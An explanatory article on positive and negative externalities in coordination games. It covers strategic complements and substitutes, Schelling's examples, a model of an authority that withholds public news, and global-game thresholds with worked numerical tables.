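# Positive and negative payoff externalities in coordination games, and how they move the threshold for acting

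## How other people's actions enter a player's payoff

In many situations, a large number of people each choose between two actions, and what each person gets depends partly on how many others choose each action. For example, depositors leave their money in a bank or withdraw it, citizens join a protest or stay at home, and firms adopt a new technology or keep the old one. Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent decisions, treats such a situation as a game in which the people are players and a payoff is a number that measures how well a player does. An externality is the effect of one player's choice on another player's payoff, positive if it helps and negative if it harms.

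In a coordination game, players want to do what they expect the others to do. A person has little reason to install a messaging app that nobody uses and a good reason to install one that everybody uses. In other games the incentive runs the opposite way, as when a road becomes less attractive because many drivers choose it. The sign of the externality does not always determine which way the incentive runs, because an externality can fall on the people who act, on the people who do not, or on both with different strength. With apps and roads, people join in when others' joining helps them and hold back when it harms them. But other people's vaccinations help a person while weakening the reason to get vaccinated, and other people's weapons harm a person while strengthening the reason to carry one.

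### Two payoffs and the gap between them

Suppose that each player chooses either a risky action or a safe action, in a population so large that no single choice noticeably changes the total. Write θ (theta) for the state, an uncertain fact on which the payoff of the risky action depends. For a messaging app, θ might be the quality of the app less the trouble of switching to it. Write A, the aggregate action, for the share of players who take the risky action, from 0 to 1. The simplest payoffs are straight lines in A:

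- payoff of the risky action = θ + e₁A
- payoff of the safe action = e₀A

The number e₁ is what a player who takes the risky action gains, or loses if it is negative, when A goes from 0 to 1. The number e₀ is the same thing for a player who takes the safe action. Subtracting the safe payoff from the risky one leaves the payoff gap:

- payoff gap = θ + (e₁ − e₀)A

So θ is the advantage of the risky action when nobody else takes it. A player takes the risky action when she expects the gap to be positive. If she knows θ and expects a share A to act, she acts whenever θ is greater than (e₀ − e₁)A. This cut-off falls as A rises if e₁ exceeds e₀, and rises with A if e₀ exceeds e₁.

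A player usually does not know θ. In a global game, a standard model of this situation, each player sees only a slightly noisy private signal of θ and takes the risky action if her signal is above a threshold. A lower threshold means that more people act. The threshold is harder to calculate than when θ is known, because a player's signal is also evidence about what the others have seen, but it still depends on the difference e₁ − e₀. "Risky" here means only that the action's payoff depends on θ, and in everyday cases the risky action can be a precaution.

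### Being helped and being willing

The signs of e₁ and e₀ determine whether other people's acting helps or harms a player whose own choice stays fixed. The sign of e₁ − e₀ determines whether it makes her more willing to act. If e₁ − e₀ is positive, a rise in A widens the payoff gap, and the actions are strategic complements. If it is negative, a rise in A narrows the gap, and the actions are strategic substitutes. Dastranj (2015), in *Behaviour And Games On Networks*, illustrates complements with a friend who learns to play a video game, and substitutes with a roommate who buys a fridge. The fridge benefits the other roommate but removes her reason to buy one, so a positive externality can make a player less willing to act.

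The vocabulary comes from the study of competing firms. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer 1983, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985) sorts markets by whether more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, raises or lowers its rivals' marginal profit, which is the extra profit they would earn by playing slightly more aggressively themselves. It also shows that price competition and quantity competition can each be of either kind, depending on the shape of demand, so knowing whether firms choose prices or quantities is not enough to classify the game. In a game with only two actions, the difference in payoff between them takes the place of marginal profit.

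In the textbook models of competing firms, a rival's action that helps a firm also makes the firm want to do the same, and one that harms it has the opposite effect, which may be one reason people confuse the two effects. A rival's higher price helps a firm and gives it a reason to raise its own price, while a rival's higher quantity harms a firm and gives it a reason to produce less. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, pointed out this overlap and separated the two effects by building games that combined positive and negative externalities with both strategic complements and strategic substitutes. Cooper and John (1988) had already drawn the general distinction in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, using "spillovers" for the effect of others' actions on a player's payoff and "strategic complementarity"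 for their effect on her best choice. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021) makes the same distinction for games in which players also choose their neighbours. Players whose high activity makes them attractive neighbours may make those neighbours either more or less active.

### Four combinations

When the safe payoff does not depend on A, e₀ is zero and the gap is θ + e₁A. The sign of e₁ then determines both whether a rise in A helps players who act and whether it makes players more willing to act. Wolitzky (2022) uses a model of this sort in the lecture slides *Network Effects in Markets and Games*. A person with a taste x for a new product gets x·h(A) − c from buying it, where c is the cost and h is a function that rises with the share of buyers, and gets zero from not buying. Because non-buyers get zero whatever others do, a positive externality on buyers also makes buying decisions complements.

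Let h(A) = A, and let tastes be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person then buys if her taste x is above c/A, so the required taste falls as more people buy. Suppose the cost c is 3/16. If a quarter of the population buys, the required taste is 3/4, and exactly a quarter of people have a taste above that. If three quarters buy, the required taste is 1/4, and exactly three quarters of people have a taste above that. At this cost, the product can therefore have either number of buyers, or none.

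Once the safe payoff also moves with A, help and willingness can part. The table gives one example of each combination, with illustrative numbers.

| Risky action | θ | e₁ | e₀ | Externality | Payoff gap | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a messaging app | −1 | 2 | 0 | positive | −1 + 2A | complements |
| Getting vaccinated | 1 | 1 | 3 | positive | 1 − 2A | substitutes |
| Driving after a blizzard | 1 | −2 | 0 | negative | 1 − 2A | substitutes |
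| Carrying a weapon | −1 | −1 | −3 | negative | −1 + 2A | complements |

The last three examples come from *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling's study of either-or choices. In the vaccination example, if nobody else gets vaccinated, a vaccinated person has a payoff of 1 and an unvaccinated person 0, so it is better to be vaccinated. If everybody else gets vaccinated, the vaccinated person's payoff rises to 2 and the unvaccinated person's to 3, so it is better to be unvaccinated. Other people's vaccinations raise both payoffs, but they protect the unvaccinated more. Schelling imagined a health service announcing that two thirds of the population should ideally be vaccinated and that, at two thirds, it is better to be unvaccinated. He then asked his readers what they would choose for their children.

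With weapons, every sign is reversed. Among unarmed people, an armed person gets −1 and an unarmed person gets 0. Among armed people, an armed person gets −2 and an unarmed person gets −3. The spread of weapons makes everyone worse off, but it also gives each person a reason to carry one, because going unarmed is now worse than being armed.

Carrying a tow cable is close to a pure case of an externality that falls on those who do not act. Two cars need only one cable, so a driver who carries one gains almost nothing from other drivers' cables, while a driver without one gains a great deal. In the notation above, e₁ is about zero and e₀ is positive. The messaging app is the reverse, with e₀ at zero and e₁ positive. Both externalities are positive, but the first makes people less willing to act and the second makes them more willing.

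The table leaves out games in which e₁ and e₀ have opposite signs. When drivers choose between two highways, each driver who takes Highway 2 slows the others on it and speeds up those on Highway 1. Each person who switches to metric units helps other metric users and presumably makes life slightly harder for those who keep the old units. In both cases the externality is positive for some players and negative for others, but e₁ − e₀ still has a definite sign. It is negative for the highways, which are substitutes, and positive for the units, which are complements.

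### Schelling's two lines

Schelling showed all of this in one diagram. The horizontal axis is A, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the payoff. The line for the risky action starts at height θ and has slope e₁, and the line for the safe action starts at zero and has slope e₀. (Schelling called the two choices Right and Left, and often used curves instead of straight lines.) The slope of each line is the externality on the people who have made that choice. The vertical distance between the lines is the payoff gap, which is the incentive to choose one action over the other. A person's payoff moves along a line as other people change their choices, and moves to the other line when she changes her own.

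For vaccination, both payoff lines rise. The line for the vaccinated starts higher, but the line for the unvaccinated is steeper, and they cross at A = 0.5. Below that point vaccination has the higher payoff, so more people choose it, and above it fewer do. If people can see and adapt to what others choose, the population settles at one half. For weapons, both lines fall. The line for the unarmed starts higher and drops faster, and the lines again cross at one half, but the population moves away from this crossing. When fewer than half are armed, people put their weapons down, and when more than half are armed, the rest take them up. The pattern depends on the relative slopes, or as Schelling put it, on whether the externality "favors more the choice that yields the externality".

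If the safe line lies above the risky one everywhere, the lines never cross and nobody acts. When everybody would be better off if all acted, this is a many-person prisoner's dilemma. Even then, willingness to act can rise or fall as more people act. In Schelling's whaling example, the temptation to stay out grows with cooperation, because the more the other crews limit their catch, the more whales are left for a crew that does not. When cooperating means paying a share of the cost of a lighthouse, joining gets cheaper as more people join, so the temptation to stay out shrinks. With θ = −1 and e₁ = 2, setting e₀ at 2.5 gives the whaling pattern, in which the gap goes from −1 to −1.5 as A goes from 0 to 1. Setting e₀ at 1.5 gives the lighthouse pattern, in which the gap goes from −1 to −0.5. Both externalities are positive in both cases.

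Straight lines are sometimes a bad simplification. Schelling's example is a committee meeting, where attending is pointless if there will be no quorum, worthwhile when one more person makes a difference, and unnecessary when the room is full. Attendance is a complement at low A and a substitute at high A, which straight lines cannot show. For such games, e₁ and e₀ are best read as the slopes at a particular value of A.

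### The same incentives with different results

In the table, the gap is −1 + 2A for the app and weapons games and 1 − 2A for the vaccination and driving games. A player who cares only about her own payoff therefore behaves the same way in both games of each pair. The externality affects her decision only through the difference e₁ − e₀, but it also matters for judging whether the outcome is good.

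Cooper and John proved a general version of this for identical players who choose a level of effort on a continuous scale. They used the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only her own. They showed that more than one symmetric equilibrium can exist only if there is strategic complementarity strong enough that, somewhere on the scale, a player's best effort rises at least one for one with the effort of the others. Complementarity also creates a multiplier. If a player's best effort rises by half a unit when all the others raise theirs by one, a shock to one player's incentives moves total effort by twice her direct response. An equilibrium with spillovers is inefficient, and when several equilibria exist and spillovers are positive throughout, everyone prefers the one with the most effort. The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos,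 2024) gives the same ranking for a much wider class of games with complements.

Suppose all players in the two-action game are identical and know θ. Nobody acting is an equilibrium if θ ≤ 0, and everybody acting is an equilibrium if θ + e₁ − e₀ ≥ 0. When θ is negative, both can be equilibria only if e₁ > e₀, that is, only with complements. Each player gets 0 when nobody acts and θ + e₁ when everybody does, so the sign of θ + e₁ determines which equilibrium is better for them. In the app game these payoffs are 0 and 1, so players can get stuck without an app that all would like to share. In the weapons game they are 0 and −2, so players can get stuck with everyone acting when all would be better off if nobody did.

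Substitutes have a similar split. Half the population acts in both the vaccination game and the driving game. In the vaccination game, everyone then gets 1.5 but would get 2 if everybody were vaccinated, so too few act. In the driving game, drivers get 0, the same as at home, because traffic cancels the whole value of the trip. If only a quarter drove, those drivers would get 0.5 and nobody would lose, so too many act. Schelling noticed that, for this reason, a radio announcer who exaggerates the danger after a blizzard can leave people better off than an accurate one, at least until listeners learn to discount the warnings.

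Much of the literature specifies only the difference between the payoffs from acting and not acting. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), for instance, assumes that this net payoff rises with the number of others who act, and gives firms' adoption of a new technology as an example. The net payoff is enough to predict behaviour, but it does not determine how firms that keep the old technology fare as others leave it. Without knowing that, one cannot tell whether wide adoption leaves firms better or worse off.

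### Renaming the actions

Another reason not to rely on the sign of the externality is that it depends on which action one counts. If we count the unarmed in the weapons game instead, with B = 1 − A, the payoff from going unarmed is −3 + 3B and the payoff from carrying a weapon is −2 + B. Both rise with B, so each additional unarmed person benefits everybody. In general, renaming changes the externality on those who take the counted action to −e₀ and the externality on the others to −e₁. This reverses the signs, but the difference between the two is still e₁ − e₀, so complements remain complements.

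Schelling noted in a footnote that when two choices are unnamed, externalities can be called positive or negative only once one choice is taken as the status quo. Potters and Suetens turned their positive-externality games into negative-externality ones by replacing each player's number x with m − y, where m is the highest number allowed and y is the player's new number. This did not change the incentives. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) assumes positive externalities without loss of generality on the same grounds. When firms choose quantities, for example, counting each firm's unused capacity instead of its output reverses the sign of the externality.

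In the games considered here, the sign of the externality is defined relative to the state, θ. The risky action is the one that a higher θ makes more attractive, and A counts the people who take it. For a bank whose soundness is θ, the risky action is to leave one's money in. Withdrawals harm the depositors who stay, which is the same as saying that each depositor who stays helps the others who stay, so e₁ is positive.

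Renaming the actions of only some players can turn substitutes into complements. If two housemates each want to take the bins out exactly when the other does not, their actions are substitutes. But if leaving the bins counts as "acting" for one of them, each wants to act exactly when the other does, and their actions are complements. Vives and Vravosinos describe the same relabelling for two firms that compete in quantities.

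With more players, renaming actions usually cannot turn substitutes into complements, as Neary showed in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (2026). Renaming one player's actions reverses the sign of the strategic effect between her and everyone she interacts with, but renaming both players' actions in a pair leaves the sign unchanged. To turn substitutes into complements throughout, one must therefore rename the actions of exactly one player in every interacting pair. This works if the players divide into two sides that interact only across the divide, as buyers and sellers might. It fails if three players all affect one another, because at least two of them will both be renamed or both be left alone. When payoffs depend on A, every player affects every other, so with three or more players, whether actions are complements or substitutes does not depend on how they are named.

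Neary also proved that the two-sided networks are exactly those on which every two-action game with substitutes has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. If five players form a ring and each wants to differ from the player before her, at least one always wants to switch. Games with identical players that depend only on A don't have this problem, because no player needs to differ from anyone in particular. The population only has to split in the right proportion, which is one half in the vaccination and driving games.

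## A public announcement to people whose actions affect everyone equally

When e₁ and e₀ are equal, Schelling's two payoff lines are parallel. Other people's choices then raise or lower the payoffs to acting and not acting by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at θ whatever the value of A. The actions are neither complements nor substitutes, and the externality affects only how well people fare. In *Public Communication with Externalities*, Lukyanov, Shamruk and colleagues (2022) model this case to study what a well-meaning authority with some information about θ would tell the public.

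### The model

Each player in a large population chooses the risky action (a = 1) or the safe one (a = 0) and gets

- payoff = rA + aθ

The number r is the externality, and e₁ and e₀ both equal r. The paper uses a liquidity shortage as an example of positive r and the COVID pandemic as an example of negative r. Simpler examples fit the formula more exactly. In a valley where each household decides whether to light a stove, everyone breathes the same smoke whether or not they light one, so r is negative, and θ is the value of the heat minus the price of the wood. In a team that shares a bonus equally, one member's effort raises everyone's bonus by the same amount, whether or not they work hard, so r is positive.

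Nobody sees θ. Everyone starts with the same belief about it, a normal distribution with mean μ and precision γ, where precision is one divided by the variance. Each player then gets a private signal x, equal to θ plus noise with precision β. The sender, an authority such as a central bank or a health ministry, has probability p of getting its own signal y of θ, with precision α. If it gets one, it can publish y or keep quiet, but it cannot alter y. The players choose after hearing the announcement or hearing nothing. The sender is benevolent, meaning it wants to maximize the sum of the players' payoffs.

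### Two thresholds

A player who has seen x and heard y expects θ to be the average of her three pieces of information, weighted by their precision:

- expected θ = (αy + βx + γμ) / (α + β + γ)

If she acts, she expects to get this plus r times the expected value of A. If she doesn't act, she expects to get only r times the expected value of A. The term with r is the same in both cases and cancels, so she acts when her expected θ is positive. Solving for x gives the threshold above which she acts:

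- x̂(y) = −(αy + γμ) / β

Better public news lowers the threshold, which does not depend on r. The player does not have to guess what the others will do, so there is only one equilibrium after the sender's announcement.

The sender does its sums differently. In a population of N people, one more person acting raises A by 1/N, which changes each of N payoffs by r/N, or r in total. The person who acts receives only r/N of this herself and ignores it, but the sender counts all of it. It therefore wants a player to act when r plus her expected θ is positive, which gives another threshold:

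- x*(y) = −(αy + γμ + (α + β + γ)r) / β

The difference x̂ − x* is (α + β + γ)r/β, which rises with the precision of the sender's signal and falls with the precision of the players' signals. Lukyanov and colleagues attribute the last effect to better-informed players making up for their neglect of the externality. A simpler explanation is that the sender and the players always disagree by exactly r about how high θ must be, and the less weight a player gives her own signal, the more that signal must change to move her expected θ by r.

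Suppose α, β and γ all equal 1 and μ is 0. The table gives the two thresholds for three values of r, and the average share of players who act when the sender publishes y = 0.

| r | Players' threshold | Sender's preferred threshold | Share who act at y = 0 | Share the sender wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −y | −y − 1.5 | 50% | 89% |
| 0 | −y | −y | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | −y | −y + 1.5 | 50% | 11% |

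Half of the players act in every row, and the sign of r determines only whether that is too few or too many. Cooper and John likewise found too little effort in their games with positive spillovers and too much in those with negative ones, whether the efforts are complements or substitutes.

### Why the sender keeps some news back

Suppose that r is 0.5 and θ is −0.2. If people know this, nobody acts and everyone gets 0. But if everyone believed that θ was 0.1, all would act, and each would get 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An authority that corrected the mistake would lower everyone's payoff from 0.3 to 0. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found a more general version of this in games where players choose an action on a continuous scale. If the outcome would be inefficient even with θ known to all, more precise private or public information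 can lower welfare, because it can move people closer to the choice they would make if they knew θ and further from the best one.

However, the benevolent sender does not hide all bad news. Let s be the threshold that players use when they hear nothing. A sender that has seen y must either publish it, which sets the threshold at −y, or keep quiet, which leaves it at s. With r = 0.5, the sender's preferred threshold is −y − 1.5. Its payoff falls as the threshold moves away from that point in either direction, so it chooses roughly whichever of −y and s is nearer.

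If the news is good, −y is below s, and publishing gets more people to act than silence does, so the sender publishes. If the news is mildly bad, −y is above s, and publishing would discourage people the sender wants to act, so it stays silent. If the news is very bad, silence would lead far too many people to act, so the sender publishes. For example, at y = −4 the sender would like a threshold of 2.5. Publishing gives a threshold of 4, which makes people too cautious, but silence gives one near 0, which is worse.

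The sender therefore conceals an interval of news. At its upper end, players use the same threshold after the announcement as after silence. At its lower end, the excess of people acting after silence is exactly as harmful as the shortfall after the announcement. When r is negative, everything is reversed, and the sender hides mildly good news because it would lead too many people to act. For masks, where r is positive, the paper concludes that officials would be more willing to publish evidence that masks work very well or not at all than to publish mixed results.

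The interval is empty when r is 0 and widens with the size of r, because a sender whose preferred threshold is further from the players' own prefers silence over a wider range of news. If the sender is almost never informed, players learn almost nothing from silence, and s is 0 in the numerical example. The sender then hides any y between −1.28 and 0 when r is 0.25, and any y between −2.13 and 0 when r is 0.5.

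Players know that the sender behaves in this way, but they can't tell concealment from ignorance. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) describes the same difficulty for investors who hear nothing from a company's managers, and it too leads to partial disclosure. If the sender in the example has a signal half of the time and r is 0.5, players respond to silence with a threshold of about 0.19 instead of 0, and the sender hides news between about −2.28 and −0.19. (These figures follow Bayes' rule. The paper's own equation for s gives concealment the weight p, as though an informed sender always kept quiet, and so makes players too suspicious.)

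The sender can hide bad news only because silence might also mean that it has no signal. If it always had one, players would know that silence meant concealment and would assume some average of the hidden news. The sender would then do better to publish the least bad of that news. That would make the average of the rest worse, so the next least bad item would be worth publishing too, and so on until the sender hid nothing.

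### Why a biased sender can do better

Now suppose the sender also has a private interest, worth bA, in how many people act. It then prefers the threshold that a benevolent sender would prefer if the externality were r + b. A sender with a negative b dislikes the risky action. If r is 0.5, a bias of −0.25 therefore halves the conflict with the players, and a bias of −0.5 removes it, so the sender publishes everything.

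A small bias of this kind gives the players a higher average payoff than a benevolent sender would, because it makes them less suspicious of silence. When b falls slightly below zero, the sender publishes some news that it used to hide. This barely lowers the players' payoff, because the news lies at the ends of the interval, where a benevolent sender was indifferent between publishing and silence. Since the players know that the sender now hides less, they use a lower threshold when they hear nothing, and more of them act. With a positive r, too few people were acting, so this is a clear gain. (In the paper's text, the silence threshold increases at this point, but the paper's own proposition implies that it decreases.) For a negative r, the same argument favours a sender with a slight liking for the risky action.

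The example shows the size of the effect. Take r = 0.5 and a sender that has a signal half of the time.

| Sender | News it hides | Threshold after silence | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.532 |
| Benevolent | −2.28 to −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.547 |
| Bias of −0.25 | −1.38 to −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.552 |
| Bias of −0.5 | none | 0 | 0.554 |

Full publication adds 0.022 to the average payoff, and the benevolent sender's silences lose about a third of that gain. Each silence is good for the players, given what the sender knows at the time. But the silences also make people suspicious, and therefore too cautious when the sender really has no news. In the example, this caution lowers the average payoff by more than the silences raise it.

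Full publication is not quite the best outcome either. If the bias is slightly weaker than −0.5, the sender hides a very short interval of mildly bad news. Participation rises when the sender hides this news and falls when it has no news to publish, but in the example the fall offsets only about two thirds of the rise. The best bias therefore lies between 0 and −r, although here it improves on full publication by less than 0.001.

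Lukyanov and colleagues apply the result to credit rating agencies, the firms that grade the safety of debt. The companies that issue the debt usually pay for the ratings, which gives an agency a reason to be generous. Many reformers want investors to pay instead, but Lukyanov and colleagues argue that this would remove only one of two biases. An agency that cares about investors also worries that a downgrade will start a panic, so it still leans towards good ratings. They suggest making good ratings more burdensome for an agency to give than bad ones, for example by scrutinising ratings above investment grade more strictly. They make a similar case for harsh leaders, because a kind leader keeps bad news from the team to avoid discouraging it, and the team learns not to trust the leader's silence.

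These applications require r to be positive and to apply equally to everyone. For instance, an investor who has sold a security would have to gain as much from other people holding it as an investor who still owns it.

### What the result needs

The model assumes that the sender can withhold its signal but cannot misreport it, and leaves open what would happen if it could. *Cheap Talk to Multiple Receivers* (Dietrich, Le Quement and Tvede, 2022) studies a similar conflict with messages that nobody can verify. The players choose actions on a continuous scale, and the sender always wants somewhat higher actions than they choose by themselves. Complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium, because the sender would exaggerate a little if players believed every message. Under certain conditions, the sender can still credibly announce whether the state is in the lower or the upper part of its range.

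Bias still helps in that setting. Dietrich and colleagues show that a sender who wants to maximise the players' total payoff can raise it by letting someone who puts a small penalty on high actions make the announcement. In their example of firms that compete in quantities, a sender who gives equal weight to profits and consumers can't communicate perfectly, but with two firms, a sender who puts two thirds of the weight on profits can.

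The sender in the model also decides what to publish after seeing the news and cannot commit to a rule beforehand. A sender that could commit would choose the rule that is best on average, taking into account how players will interpret its silences. The difference matters when comparing results, because much of the literature on public warnings assumes commitment, as do many studies of policies for disclosing a bank's soundness. Hu and Zhou (2022), for example, let a welfare-maximising authority commit to a policy for disclosing how severe a disease is when hospitals may become congested. Newer research examines when commitment is unnecessary. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies senders who privately choose what evidence to look for and then which of it to disclose, whereas the sender here either receives a signal or doesn't.

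The paper proves that an equilibrium exists only for small enough values of p, the chance that the sender is informed. The proof starts from p = 0, where silence carries no information, and extends the result by continuity to values of p below some limit that the paper doesn't calculate. An equilibrium may still exist for larger p, and the paper's numerical examples use p = 4/5. But the argument that silence becomes less suspicious as b falls relies on the same condition, so the general result about bias is proved only for senders who are seldom informed.

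### Neither complements nor substitutes

The paper's introduction and conclusion describe a different game from the one in its formula. In the introduction, actions are complements, since a depositor has a stronger incentive to withdraw if she knows others are withdrawing, and an employee is more willing to work hard if her colleagues do. In the formula, other people's choices do not affect the incentive to act.

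One of the epidemic examples does not fit the formula either. In a footnote on COVID, A stands for panic buying of food and a low θ stands for the emergency. But a low θ makes the action counted by A less attractive, while an emergency makes people buy more. The formula would fit only if the risky action were refraining from panic buying. Refraining leaves more food for others, so r would be positive, and the sender would hide mildly bad news instead of mildly good news. The later epidemic example, in which A counts the people who keep up an active life, does match a negative r, provided those people endanger those who stay home as much as they endanger one another.

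The paper derives that a conservative sender, one biased against the risky action, is better when r is positive, and an aggressive sender is better when r is negative. Its conclusion instead recommends a conservative sender when actions are strategic complements and an aggressive one when they are substitutes. The two statements agree only if positive externalities always go with complements, and they do not.

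To see what goes wrong, consider the general payoffs with separate e₁ and e₀. One more person acting affects the share A who act by e₁ each and the share 1 − A who don't by e₀ each, so her effect on everyone else is

- e₁A + e₀(1 − A)

The sign of this sum determines whether a benevolent sender wants more or fewer people to act than act on their own. In the weapons game of the previous section, where e₁ is −1 and e₀ is −3, the sum is negative at every A even though the actions are complements, so a benevolent sender already wants fewer people armed than the players do. Appointing a sender with an additional dislike of weapons, as the conclusion advises, would widen this conflict and lead to more concealment. The problem is reversed in the vaccination game, where the actions are substitutes. The advice there would be to appoint a sender who privately favours vaccination, but a benevolent sender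 already wants more people vaccinated than choose to be.

For the words to fit, the externality would have to depend on the player's own action. The smallest change is to multiply it by a:

- payoff = a(θ + rA)

This sets e₀ to zero, as in the messaging-app game, so the sign of r also determines whether the actions are complements or substitutes. The paper's explanation of its diagram also suggests this payoff, since it attributes the sender's conflict with the players to the effect of A on those who take the risky action. But the derivation of x̂ would no longer hold, because the term with r would not cancel and each player would have to estimate how many others will act.

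She would also weigh the announcement differently, because it is evidence of what others have heard as well as of θ. Angeletos and Pavan calculated this effect for their continuous actions. With the precisions used above, a player who cares only about θ puts two thirds of her weight on the shared information (the common starting belief and the announcement together). That share rises to 0.8 if she wants to raise her own action by half a unit when the average rises by one, and falls to 0.57 if she wants to lower it by half a unit. In the model of Lukyanov and colleagues, the share is two thirds for every r.

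## The threshold when the externality falls only on those who take the risk

In many activities, people who stay out also escape the effects of other people's taking part. A trader who stays at home gains nothing from a busy market, and a person on the shore loses nothing when a lake fills with fishing boats. The payoffs are then

- payoff of the risky action = θ + rA
- payoff of the safe action = 0

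so e₁ is r and e₀ is zero, and a player's choice now depends on how many others she expects to act.

In the market example, r is positive (0.4) because more stalls attract more shoppers, and θ is what a trader would earn, after costs, by running the only stall. In the lake example, r is negative (−0.4) because the boats take one another's fish, and θ is what a lone boat would earn.

### When everyone knows the state

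Suppose everyone knows θ. In the market, a trader should open a stall if θ is above 0, even if nobody else does, and should stay home if θ is below −0.4, even if everybody else opens. Between −0.4 and 0, "all act" and "none act" are both equilibria. At θ = −0.1, for example, each trader earns 0.3 if all open, and a trader who opened alone would lose 0.1.

On the lake, the uncertain range is θ between 0 and 0.4. If nobody else fishes, a boat earns θ, so someone should go out. If everybody fishes, each boat earns θ − 0.4, which is negative, so someone should stay ashore. In equilibrium, the share that fishes is θ/0.4, and fishing earns nothing. At θ = 0.1, a quarter of the population fishes, but the payoffs don't determine which people do.

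### Why the player at the threshold expects half the others to act

Now suppose that nobody sees θ. Each player sees a private signal equal to θ plus noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. Before seeing her signal, a player considers all values of θ equally likely. Suppose also that everybody acts when their signal is above some threshold k. A player whose signal is exactly k can reason as follows.

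1. θ lies between k − ε and k + ε, and every value in that range is equally likely.
2. If θ is k − ε, nobody's signal can be above k, so A is 0. If θ is k + ε, nobody's signal can be below k, so A is 1.
3. Between these extremes, A rises in a straight line with θ. It equals (θ − k + ε)/2ε.
4. Since every θ in the range is equally likely, every A between 0 and 1 is equally likely too, and its average is one half.

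Her expected payoff from acting is therefore k + r/2. Players just above the threshold want to act and players just below it do not, so the player exactly at the threshold must be indifferent. Setting her payoff to zero gives

- threshold = −r/2

which is −0.2 in the market and +0.2 on the lake. The width of the noise does not appear in the formula.

The uniform noise makes the sums easy, but Morris and Shin (2000), in the survey *Global Games*, show that a player at the threshold has the same belief about A for any shape of noise. She learns about θ from her signal, but nothing about her rank, meaning the share of other players whose signals are higher than hers. Similarly, a person who knew her own height but nothing about anyone else's could not tell whether she was tall. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) uses this idea to derive a unique outcome from the beliefs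 of players who think they are close to the middle of the ranking.

Morris and Shin point out that players can find the right action with a much simpler procedure. A player estimates θ from her signal, assumes that every value of A is equally likely, and takes the better action. That assumption is false for most players. If ε is 0.1, a trader with a signal of 0.1 knows that everyone else's signal is above −0.2 and that all of them will open. But she opens under either belief, and the two beliefs also lead to the same action at every other signal.

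The procedure also works when payoffs are not linear, as long as the payoff gap never falls as A rises. The threshold is then the state at which the gap, averaged over all values of A from 0 to 1, is zero. Morris and Shin apply this to lenders who must each either renew a loan of 1 or take collateral worth κ (kappa). In a simple version, the borrower's project fails if the share of lenders who refuse to renew exceeds θ. A lender who considers every A equally likely gives the project a chance θ of surviving, so she renews if θ is above κ. More collateral therefore makes lenders refuse to renew in more states, and this can outweigh the protection it gives them. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the loan is worth 1 on average with no collateral and 0.75 with collateral of 0.5.

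### Ruling out every other strategy

The calculation above gives a threshold at which nobody wants to change her behaviour. The result is stronger when r is positive, because players who reason carefully enough about one another must use that threshold.

The argument removes strategies in rounds. In the market example with ε = 0.1, a trader with a signal above 0 expects to profit even if she is alone, so she opens. A trader with a signal below −0.4 expects a loss even if everyone opens, so she stays at home. In the second round, traders take this behaviour for granted. A trader whose signal is exactly 0 expects half the others to have signals above 0, and those traders will certainly open. Their presence is worth at least 0.2 to her, so she should open too, and so should traders with slightly lower signals. This round extends down to a signal of −0.076, where a trader expects 19% of the others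 to have signals above 0, and their presence just covers the loss she would expect if she were alone. Similar reasoning from below shows that traders with signals below −0.324 should stay at home. Each further round starts from the results of the previous one.

| Round | Traders open above | Traders stay at home below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.076 | −0.324 |
| 3 | −0.121 | −0.279 |
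| 4 | −0.149 | −0.251 |
| 5 | −0.166 | −0.234 |
| Limit | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Game theorists already used this method, called iterated elimination of dominated strategies, when Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). They showed that, with two players and two actions each, elimination leaves only the risk-dominant outcome as the noise vanishes. In a symmetric game with two equilibria, this is the outcome in which both players choose the action that is better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Morris and Shin extend the argument to a large population with the payoff θ − 1 + A, which is the game here with r = 1 and the state shifted by 1. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) extends it to any number of players and actions, although with more than two actions the surviving outcome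 can depend on the shape of the noise.

The outcome is unique however small the noise is, but both equilibria return when there is none, because even a little noise leaves people unsure of what others know. A trader with a signal of −0.15 knows that θ is below 0 and that opening alone would be a mistake. But θ could be as high as −0.05, and another trader could then have a signal of 0.05 and open regardless of what others do. A trader with a worse signal can't expect to meet such a person, but she can expect to meet someone who does. When everyone sees θ exactly and it is below 0, they all know that nobody will open regardless, so this chain of expectations can't start.

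The chain of reasoning gets longer as the noise gets smaller. With ε = 0.1, the upper limit comes within 0.01 of −0.2 in the eighth round. With ε = 0.01, getting that close takes more than fifty rounds. Nobody reasons that far, so the simple procedure matters as a description of what real people might do, and laboratory experiments can test it.

### What public information does

So far, players have had no common information about θ. Now suppose everyone also sees a public estimate y, which could be an announcement or a shared starting belief. The errors in both kinds of information are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ (sigma) for the private signals and τ (tau) for the public estimate.

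The player at the threshold has a signal only just good enough to make her act. If the public estimate is good, she can now infer that her signal is probably lower than most, so she expects more than half of the others to act. If the public estimate is bad, she expects fewer than half to act.

The table shows the effect in the market for σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2. The third column shows what the threshold would be if players used y to estimate θ but still expected half the others to act.

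| Public estimate y | Share the player at the threshold expects to act | Threshold if she expected half | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| −0.2 | 50% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.4 | 30% | −0.15 | −0.05 |

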